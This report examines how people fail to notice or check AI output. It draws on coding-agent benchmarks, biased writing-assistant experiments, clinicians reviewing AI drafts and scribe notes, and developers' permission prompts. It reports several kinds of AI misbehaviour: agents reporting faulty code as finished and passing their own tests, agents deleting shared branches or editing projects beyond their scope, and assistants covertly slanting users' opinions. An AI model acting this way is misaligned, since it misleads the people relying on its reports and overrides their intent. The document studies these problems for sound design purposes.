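A wrong guess does more harm when later work depends on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never saw the results.

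On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time and 51% of the chains. Much of that drop comes from failures compounding over a chain. If every request had an independent 5% chance of failure, only 36% of 20-request chains would have no failures (0.95^20). The agents had no failures in 39% of attempts, and their completion rate reached 51% because later requests sometimes repaired an earlier mistake.

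The better evidence that mistakes spread comes from comparing the same later requests on different starting code. The requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on code that still contained an undetected mistake than on the human developers' own code. On agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests, they failed an average of only one point more often than on human code. The trouble therefore came from errors in work that agents had reported as finished, not from agents' code being generally hard to work with.

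Many of these errors were plain bugs, and some resemble the choices described above. For nearly all the models, the most common cause was breaking something unrelated to the request. Another was leaving part of the specification undone. The agents usually relied on tests they had written themselves, so any misunderstanding in the code would also be in the tests. If an agent takes "preserving structured fields" to allow overwriting, it will write a test that expects overwriting, and the code will pass.

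A second agent was not much help as a reviewer. Cuadron and Gupta had each model judge finished code without knowing who had written it, and the models were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code, while the GPT models rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code.

When the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed, and gave it one chance to repair the work after each failed request, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Naming the failing test once helped about as much as repeating the bare message three times. But with repairs, the agent also broke something that had worked before in more of the chains, an increase of 3 to 9 percentage points. Cuadron and Gupta advise users to try out each piece of work before asking for another that depends on it.

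## What users notice and how far they rely on the tool

To catch a coding agent's wrong guess before building on it, a programmer has to know that the agent made a choice and then check it. People can fail at either step. A phone owner may not know that the camera software generated the roof tiles in a photograph. A doctor who signs an AI-written note knows that AI wrote it but may not read it to the end.

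### Do people know they are using AI?

In a Gallup survey (2025), 36% of American adults said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, while 99% had used at least one of six common products that contain AI. Gallup ran the survey online with Telescope, an organisation that invests in AI, from 26 November to 4 December 2024. The 3,975 respondents came from a panel that Gallup recruits by random sampling, and the margin of error is at most 2.6 percentage points.

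Gallup measured the gap by asking people whether they had used AI-enabled products and, separately, which products they had used, including Siri, Google Maps, Instagram, Netflix and eBay (Jones, 2025, *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps*). Most respondents recognised that assistants such as Siri and Alexa use AI, but fewer recognised it in weather apps, maps and streaming services.

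Some of this gap probably comes from how people understand the word "AI", not from the products. According to Tech Brew (2025), the survey defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Someone may know that a map app works out the fastest route and still not think of that as a task for human intelligence. Results also differ between surveys. Brookings, a US think tank, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 57% of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, far more than Gallup's 36% for a whole week.

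A person can also know that a product contains AI without knowing what the AI decided. Gallup didn't ask respondents whether Netflix had chosen the picture on a film's tile, or whether a map had left out a slower but prettier road. A survey about silent judgment calls would have to ask about particular decisions, which is hard when respondents don't know about them. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know what the software did.

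### Writing assistants that favour one side

Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help, and the rest used an editor that suggested how to continue, much as Gmail does. The suggestions came from GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, which had hidden instructions to argue to one group of these writers that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad. A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the writer paused, and the writer could accept it word by word or keep typing.

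People who had the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue in a given sentence that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Convenience explains some of this, since people who finished quickly were more affected, but those who spent four to six minutes on their posts also shifted. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took 11.5% whole from the model, so most of them were not just pressing the accept key.

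Both the participants' posts and their opinions shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinion against social media by a slightly smaller amount.

Few of the writers noticed the slant. Only 10% of people whose view matched the assistant's disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among people it contradicted, 30% disagreed and more than half agreed. In the first group, 34% said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% in the second. These figures are an imperfect measure of noticing, since someone might find one-sided suggestions reasonable. Jakesch and colleagues also waited until after the task to ask people for their earlier opinion, and by then the assistant had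 slightly influenced the answers.

The slant was deliberately strong, so the experiment shows what an assistant could do, not what ordinary assistants do. As with code completion, the writer sees every word but not the alternatives. Here, the alternatives are the arguments that an assistant with other instructions would have offered.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a larger follow-up, published in March 2026. Its two experiments involved over 2,500 people in all and covered questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who received slanted suggestions ended almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who did not. About three-quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". A chatbot-style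 warning that the AI can make mistakes did not prevent the shift in opinion.

The shift in opinion also occurred among people who accepted none of the suggestions, roughly 30% of participants according to PsyPost. PsyPost also reports that the suggestions moved opinion more than the same arguments did when shown as a fixed list. The finding about the 30% is less secure than the main result, because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who accepted none may differ from the rest in other ways. If it holds, a log of accepted suggestions would miss part of the assistant's influence.

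*Reactive Writers* (2026), which combines 19 interviews with an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, helps explain why writers don't notice. Participants felt in full control and willingly accepted suggestions they agreed with, but people agree with many things they would not have brought up. Suppose a writer opposed to standardised tests plans to complain about their cost, and the assistant suggests a sentence about stress. The writer agrees that tests are stressful, accepts the sentence and goes on to write about stress. In the study, the finished essays substantially reflected the topics the assistant favoured, although they didn't copy its bias exactly.

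Telling people which way a model leans seems to change how they respond, at least with chatbots. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans, each holding an economic view that mainstream economists reject, discussed the question with ChatGPT. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue for the economists' view while staying truthful. Among people who saw no warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points among those who first read a short warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party, and by 0.86 among those who read a longer one. The short warning therefore reduced persuasion by 23% and the longer one by 28%.

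A message that mentioned bias without giving its direction had less effect than either warning, which may be why the general disclaimer failed in the autocomplete study. However, general warnings about error did reduce reliance on wrong advice in some of the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. The chatbot was arguing for the position that most economists hold, so the warnings made people less willing to accept good information and did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

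### Doctors who reply from AI drafts

Many American health systems now give doctors an AI-written draft reply to each message a patient sends. The doctor knows that software wrote the draft and has to press send. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors check the drafts.

In one study, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed and edited 18 drafts in a simulated inbox. Four drafts contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them as a misspelt medicine, out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the treatment of a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

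In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent a given faulty draft unchanged. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in place. An edited draft therefore doesn't prove that the doctor checked the medical content, because they may only have softened the opening line and added a greeting.

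The study had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it can't show how many extra errors the drafts caused. Even without a draft, some doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis or the blood clot, since patients describe their symptoms in confusing ways, and a hurried doctor could give outdated vaccine advice from memory. The results do show that the doctors' review did not stop most of the errors in the drafts.

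### Radiologists who were given the wrong answer

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues offers a better comparison because it tested the same people with both right and wrong advice. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked on the standard scale. Beside each image was a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

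| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the advice was correct, but the more experienced ones did better when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists relied on the tool too much, getting more than half of the cases with wrong advice wrong although the image in front of them contained all the evidence they needed.

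The percentages don't say how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion at all. A study of 223 health professionals, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites, did compare advice with a baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions in simulated cases, and wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below the baseline. (The review says that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. It presumably means the odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.)

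### Errors in AI-written clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note, which the doctor reviews and signs. This sign-off is the main safeguard, so it matters how many errors the draft notes contain and how many the doctor misses.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, most of them recorded with real clinicians or taken from a research collection, through three commercial AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of the more important ones, and a third settled disagreements. Errors survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians checked separate samples of the surviving errors, without knowing which items the models had rejected, and upheld 32 of 33.

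A tired reader would miss some of the errors. Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note described the rash under the physical examination heading. Anyone reading the note later would think a doctor had seen the rash.

The rate of 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the checkers were. Fox and colleagues rechecked a fifth of the notes with the same models and evidence, changing only the instruction. The models confirmed 9.3% of the possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The share of sampled notes counted as containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%. The scribes also had no access to patient records, which would have supplied names and dates in many clinics. Leaving out invented identities and dates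 lowers the 31.3% rate to 24.8%.

Doctors who rate their own notes find far fewer problems. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. The physicians assessed 356 of the notes and judged 94.7% of those free from significant errors. Fox and colleagues counted less serious errors too, which accounts for some of the difference. But the physicians' ratings can't include errors they overlooked when reading the notes, and those are the errors that matter most here.

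In the same pilot, physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) completely unedited, and the median share of words they changed was 9%. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A physician who changes almost nothing may be trusting the software too much, or may speak in a way the software handles well. Distinguishing between these explanations requires comparing the notes with a correct record of the consultation, which editing logs don't provide.

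Human notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by a scribe maker that found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports a broader test, in which AI notes were consistently worse than clinicians' notes, especially in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. According to Fox and colleagues, the test compared eleven scribe products with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases, and the 30 raters didn't know which notes were which.

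Doctors cannot catch some errors. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. The scribes carried 11 and 12 of them into the note, and one scribe carried over all ten mistakes in translating the patient's words. In one example, the interpreter left out the patient's remark about not hearing well. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would find that the resulting note matched the conversation. Signing it is not over-reliance, because the doctor had no way to discover the omission.

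### Programmers and permission prompts

Doctors get a finished text to check, whereas programmers who use coding agents also have to judge actions as they happen. Some research suggests that programmers overrate the work they do with AI. In one study, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but trusted it more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites two more comparisons. Becker and colleagues found that AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers working on code they knew well, although the developers felt faster. Balepur and colleagues found that students with coding agents completed more at first but understood the code less well.

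Salerno and colleagues studied what practitioners do when an agent asks for permission to run a command or change a file. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. They asked some questions only of the 107 who had noticed such requests or weren't sure whether they had.

| What survey respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They fully understand how the agent behaves | 73.0% of 115 |
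| They doubt actions that agents claim to be taking | 62.6% of 115 |
| They review the agent's changes by hand | 73.9% of 115 |
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% of 107 |
| They have become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% of 107 |
| They approve requests by default | 20.6% of 107 |
| They let the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% of 107 |

In the first two rows, 73.0% claim full understanding and 62.6% have doubts, so at least 35.6% must do both. The interviews help explain this, because people felt confident about what they could see, such as changed files and logs, and unsure about the rest. "I only understand the output of what it's giving me," one said. Interviewees also claimed less understanding than the survey respondents did, with almost half describing partial understanding or none.

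People who had doubts did not always check. Interviewees said they skimmed requests, or clicked through familiar ones, because an agent that stops every ten seconds saves no time. Under a deadline, one would generate code, test it and ship it without reading any of it. Of the respondents, 42.1% said they sometimes skip the agent's explanation of its reasoning because of time, tiredness or the amount of text.

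People looked harder at requests that seemed risky. When a request was to write, delete or gain extra privileges, 76.6% did so, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if the risk is visible in the request. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something they hadn't expected. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed other projects too. That agent had stayed within its permission, so no prompt could have warned the user.

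Approval rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the requests were harmful. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, but if nearly all the requests are harmless, users are right to approve nearly all of them. They also cite a more informative experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

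The researchers found survey respondents through contacts, social media and online forums, which probably attracted people with strong views on agents. They warn against applying the percentages to all software practitioners. The answers are also self-reported, and people tend to describe themselves favorably, so the 33.6% figure for those who admit to having become less careful is likely an undercount.

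### Planted errors and real ones

To study reliance, researchers need the tool to make errors, and they usually plant more than a good tool would make. Four of the 18 message drafts were wrong (22%), as were 12 of the last 40 mammogram suggestions (30%). The two-thirds of replies sent with mistakes in them is a share of the faulty drafts only, not of all the replies doctors send in practice.

The effect of planting errors on the share that people miss is less obvious. People may be more alert when errors are frequent, and so miss a larger share when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that vigilance may have dropped in their own study because most drafts were fine. A better tool could therefore produce fewer errors in total but leave its users worse at catching each one. Planted errors are also not always more common than real ones. By Fox and colleagues' count, the scribes' notes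 contained errors more often than the message drafts did.

People in an experiment also have less to lose. The simulated inbox put no patients at risk, and participants in the 2023 writing study earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes. In live use, clinicians have been choosier about AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes the same pattern in other live pilots, where few clinicians took up the drafts and those who did nearly always had to edit them. This is reassuring only up to a point, because the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study edited drafts too.

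A trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists offers some evidence that doctors don't simply copy AI assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could not tell the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. The researchers read this as evidence against direct adoption, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually reached the conclusions doctors would have reached on their own. The trial did not include planted errors, which would have helped show whether doctors were copying the chatbot or agreeing with it.

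### When reliance makes sense

Checking everything has a cost, and a person who trusts a good tool may do better overall than one who doesn't. Whether this holds depends on four quantities. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, R the user's accuracy when it is right, W the user's accuracy when it is wrong, and B the user's accuracy without it. With the tool, the user's overall accuracy is:

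(1 − e) × R + e × W

This is higher than B as long as *e* is below (R − B) / (R − W).

In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the tool's suggestion was right (R) and 19.8% when it was wrong (W). The review does not give their accuracy without the tool (B), so suppose it is 70%. The tool would then lower their accuracy if more than (79.7 − 70) / (79.7 − 19.8), or about 16%, of its suggestions were wrong. In the experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, so these readers would do worse with the tool (62%) than alone. With a tool that was wrong in 2% of cases, they would reach about 78%, even though they would still accept most of its errors.

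If the unaided figure for very experienced readers is 80%, the limit drops to about 6%. These readers resist wrong suggestions much better, but the limit is lower because they have so little to gain from right ones. A tool that helps beginners could make experts worse.

The formula treats W as fixed, but Biro and colleagues' point about vigilance implies that W falls as the tool improves. The formula also counts every error as equally bad. A typo in a greeting and a missed case of ketoacidosis would lower accuracy by the same amount, though a doctor could reasonably accept the tool's wording while checking each diagnosis in full. The formula doesn't account for who bears the errors, which may fall mostly on people with unusual names or rare diseases.

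People also rely on tools too little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well when it worked through the cases alone. The doctors had better answers available and didn't use them. This complicates advice to be more sceptical, since someone who rejects a tool's suggestions at random will also reject good ones.

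### Photographs and music

This research provides much less evidence about cameras and mastering software. Gallup's survey covered only virtual assistants, navigation, weather, streaming, shopping and social media, not the processing of a person's own photographs or recordings. The experiments on reliance all concern text, code or medical decisions.

The listening tests of automatic mastering come closest to measuring what users notice, but they did not ask musicians what a service had done to their own songs. Rick Beato noticed that his hair looked odd on YouTube, and Xiaomi owners noticed craters in their photos of the sun, but nobody counted the people who looked at such images and saw nothing wrong.

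Testing what musicians notice would be fairly simple. Researchers could give them their own mix and the automatic master at equal loudness, ask what had changed, and compare the answers with the software's settings. Photographs would be harder to test because researchers would need to know what was really in the scene. They could ask people to photograph a printed page or a model building with a phone that generates detail, then ask them which parts of the picture to trust. Even careful photographers might do badly, since generated detail looks as sharp as the rest.

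## When a tool should act, tell or ask

When it's unclear what a user wants, a tool can do nothing, ask, make the change and announce it, or make the change silently. Each option has drawbacks. Doing nothing leaves the user with work the tool could have done, a question interrupts them, and a silent mistake may go undiscovered for years, as the altered scans did. The best option depends on how likely the user is to want the change and how serious those drawbacks are.

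### Finding the cheapest option

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people arrange meetings from their email. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or make an appointment. If the probability was low, it did nothing; if it was middling, it asked; and if it was high, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

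To find the boundaries between these options, Horvitz gave a value to each of four outcomes, since the program either acts or doesn't, and the user either wanted the action or didn't. The same reasoning works with costs. Let p be the probability that the user wants the change, S the cost of an unwanted change made silently, and M the cost of failing to make a wanted one. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × S and doing nothing costs p × M, so acting is cheaper when:

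p > S / (S + M)

If a wrong silent change does 10 times as much harm as a missed change, a tool that can only make the change silently or do nothing should act when it is at least 10/11 (about 91%) sure the change is right.

Horvitz then added the option of asking. A question takes some of the user's attention, but the answer settles what the tool should do. If a question counts as a loss of 0.5, asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.5, and better than acting silently when p is below 0.95.

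LookOut displayed whatever it had filled in, so Horvitz did not need to distinguish silent actions from announced ones. Many of the tools in the earlier cases make silent changes, so a fourth option is needed. Suppose a notice costs 0.1 because it takes a moment to read, and an announced wrong change costs 2 because the user can reverse it before it does much harm. The table gives the average cost of each option at four values of p.

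| Option | Average cost | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | p × 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Ask | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Act and tell | 0.1 + (1 − p) × 2 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Act silently | (1 − p) × 10 | 7.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The cheapest option changes from one column to the next. The exact limits come from setting the costs of neighbouring options equal:

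- Doing nothing and asking cost the same when p = 0.5.
- Asking and telling cost the same when 0.5 = 0.1 + 2(1 − p), which gives p = 0.8.
- Telling and acting silently cost the same when 0.1 + 2(1 − p) = 10(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9875.

With these costs, the tool should do nothing below 0.5, ask up to 0.8, act and tell up to 0.9875, and act silently above that. Without the notice, it should ask up to 0.95 and act silently above that, so the notice replaces some questions as well as some silent changes.

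If the harm from an unnoticed error is set at 100 instead of 10, the last limit rises to about 0.999, so the tool can stay silent only if it is wrong less than about once in a thousand times. The other limits stay the same, so the tool needs to announce more of its changes but doesn't need to ask more questions.

### Costs that nobody can measure

These figures are invented, and a real tool's maker would struggle to replace them with measured ones. The burden of questions and notices is the easiest to estimate because they mostly take up time, although even that varies. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry. He also found that people spent longer looking at longer messages, up to a limit, before they wanted help with scheduling, so LookOut waited before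 offering it.

The harm from an unnoticed error is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how people use the work later. A wrong digit in a scanned page may matter to nobody, or it may end up in a building contract, and the scanner has no information about how the page will be used. The harm also differs between users. Excel's date conversion saves a shopkeeper trouble and damages a geneticist's data, but both get the same default. LookOut let people enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two limits directly. This works well for people who know the setting exists and have an opinion about it, but probably few users of any program do.

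A tool's mistake often harms someone the tool could not have asked. A doctor who accepts a drafted reply saves a minute, while the patient bears the risk of bad advice. The people who received the altered scans had never seen Xerox's warning. If a maker considers only the user when setting a tool's limits, the tool will act too readily whenever someone else bears the harm.

Makers also hear more about interruptions than about silent errors, because people can't complain about errors they haven't noticed. A company that adjusts its product in response to complaints will therefore tend to remove questions and notices, even if the silent errors do its customers more harm.

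The tool's estimate of p may also be wrong. Acting silently can save at most the cost of a notice, 0.1 here, but it can lose much more. Suppose a tool puts p at 0.99, but users want its changes only 95% of the time. It would act silently, at an average cost of 0.5, when telling would have cost 0.2. If the estimate had been right, silence would have saved only 0.02. If nobody has checked a tool's confidence against what users wanted, the tool should therefore announce its changes.

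### Doing less, and doing it correctly

Horvitz's paper lists twelve design principles, several of which reduce the harm from a wrong guess without making the guess more accurate. One is to offer a less precise service when the tool is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't work out which day a message meant, it showed the user the whole week. The user still had to pick a day, but had nothing to undo. A coding agent asked to delete old branches could apply the same principle by listing candidates and deleting none of them.

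Other principles on the list ask designers to make a service easy to start and stop, to let the user finish or refine the result, and to keep learning from what the user does. Horvitz also wanted tools to behave politely. If the user ignored its question, LookOut waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. How long it waited depended on how likely the user was to want help.

LookOut could safely treat silence as a no because it was only offering a convenience. That doesn't work for an agent halfway through a job, because its user has asked for something and may be away from the desk. The agent may have to make a provisional choice and report it later.

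### What AI companies want from their agents

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI wants the model to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This resembles Wu's test for assumptions in code, in which a choice counts only if the result depends on it. OpenAI also wants models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

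OpenAI added two principles for agents to the Spec in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The first is that an agent should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, much as a consultant works to a contract. That scope covers costs and intermediate goals as well as actions. The second is that an agent should prefer reversible approaches, disrupt as little as possible, and minimise and disclose irreversible actions. OpenAI's notes on later updates, up to August 2026, mention no change to either principle.

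In March 2026, OpenAI said that when instructions are underspecified, it expects agents to fill in details themselves rather than ask about everything, "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". How sure an agent has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.

But disclosing an irreversible action doesn't help much if the action was a mistake. In the example, the loss from a mistake that the tool announces is only 2 because the user can reverse it. If the user can't, the loss is the same as for a silent mistake. Suppose that loss is 100. Asking then has the lowest expected loss until p reaches 0.995, and telling the user afterwards never does. An agent that is about to delete a company's only backup should ask first, even if it is 99% sure.

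Anthropic's clearest published rules on intent are for Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated check approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check treats everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

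Anthropic adapted some of its examples from a log of incidents at the company. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

The check skips file edits inside the project because programmers can review them in version control, the system that records each change to the code. If an agent decides that a function should return an empty list after an error, it makes that decision through a file edit, so the check skips it. The programmer can find the line later, but nothing shows that the agent made a choice there.

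All these rules describe intended behaviour. OpenAI says its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec. In UnderSpecBench, which tested older or smaller models, agents acted about as readily when a mistake could spread as when it couldn't.

### Prompts that people stop reading

The main objection to asking and telling is that people get tired of it. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, and it uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The rate alone can't prove fatigue, since harmless requests deserve approval.

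An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused after 50 or more prompts.

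Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than programmers whose own files are at risk. But that can't easily explain why they did worse as the session went on, because they had just as little at stake at the start. Part of the decline could come from which testers reached 50 prompts, if those who clicked fastest also read least.

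The cost of 0.5 for a question assumed that the user reads it and answers correctly. If people refuse only 13.6% of unwanted actions, the other 86.4% go ahead as though nobody had asked, and the average cost of asking becomes:

0.5 + (1 − p) × 0.864 × 10

When asking is that burdensome, it is never the best option. Doing nothing is better when p is below about 0.91, and acting silently is better above it. A prompt that people approve without reading interrupts them and prevents few mistakes. Notices that nobody reads have a similar problem, since they leave people about as unaware of errors as silent action would.

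The objection therefore holds for prompts that interrupt people for every small step. Too many prompts can also lead people to switch off the useful ones. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

But people don't approve every kind of request so readily. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates don't measure care directly, because a plan contains several decisions and gives the user more to object to. Still, a plan arrives before the work starts, when changing direction is easy, and it describes what the agent intends in terms the user can judge. Wang and Zhang's approach, in which an agent listed its departures from the requirements before writing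 any code, would also fit this stage.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automated check in March, and the company began making it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. Actions the check judges safe go ahead without a prompt. When it blocks one it judges risky, the agent usually looks for another way or asks the user. On the ten-level scale of automation, this is level 9, at which the computer decides whether to inform the human. Auto mode gives people far fewer prompts to read, but doesn't alert them when the check makes a wrong decision. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

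### Aporia: asking about decisions

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* describes a research tool that asks programmers about the design of their software instead of asking permission for each command. It works like this:

1. The programmer types a goal, such as restricting who can see which details of a paper submitted to a conference.
2. Aporia generates yes/no questions about it, such as "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" Each one comes with reasons for both answers and links to the relevant code.
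3. The programmer answers, adds a comment or dismisses the question.
4. Each answer goes into a list called the Decision Bank, where the programmer can change it, withdraw it or add decisions that Aporia didn't ask about.
5. Aporia writes a set of tests for each decision.
6. When the programmer is satisfied, an agent writes the code and runs it against the tests.

In the paper's main example, a programmer remembers, when asked about reviewers, that he wants reviewing to be anonymous in both directions. An ordinary agent might have put one-way anonymity in the middle of a long plan, and he would probably have approved the plan without realising there was a choice.

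In early trials, participants felt overwhelmed when Aporia showed many questions at once and sat idle when it showed too few, so the researchers settled on five at a time. They also replaced open questions with yes/no ones, which took less effort to answer.

The researchers tested Aporia with six professional engineers and eight students. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, and both tools used the same model. The tasks were the access rule for papers and a ranked list of suitable reviewers. Afterwards, without looking at the code, the programmers described how their program behaved. The researchers compared these descriptions, rule by rule, with the code.

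| Measure | With Aporia | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rules each person described, on average | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Described rules that the code contradicted | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Rules in the code that the person didn't mention, on average | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Mental demand, as rated by participants | 2.50 | 2.43 |
| Frustration, as rated by participants | 1.79 | 1.43 |

The difference in contradicted rules was statistically significant, at about 0.5 mistaken beliefs per person with Aporia and 1.25 with Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let those users open the paper itself. The differences in unmentioned rules and reported workload were not significant.

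People also made about three times as many active decisions with Aporia. Nine of the 14 said it had raised points they hadn't thought of. With Claude Code, seven voiced doubts about their own design when they had to describe it for the survey, but none were observed doing so with Aporia.

Aporia's questions may still burden its users. With 14 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in workload, and frustration ratings were slightly higher with Aporia. The researchers chose tasks full of open design decisions and don't claim the method suits bug fixes. Nobody used Aporia for longer than 25 minutes, which is too short for the fatigue that Anthropic measured to build up fully. The survey also asked about the kind of rule that Aporia's questions raise, so its users had in effect practiced the answers. The comparison measured how well people understood their programs,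 not whether the programs were better.

Some habits from permission prompts appeared even in this short test. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. Another would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper but accepted it because Aporia showed that the existing code already had one. That could be a sensible use of evidence or deference to the tool. Most participants didn't always engage with the tests, which they rated far less useful than the Decision Bank. The researchers think the Decision Bank rated higher because its list was easy to skim.

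Aporia can also fail to ask about something important, and the researchers consider finding the right questions an unsolved problem. Many participants said they would use this way of working when they were unsure what they wanted or when the task was critical, and an ordinary agent for small edits with clear goals. This agrees with the cost calculation, in which questions are worthwhile when p is moderate or errors are serious.

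### Comparing the remedies

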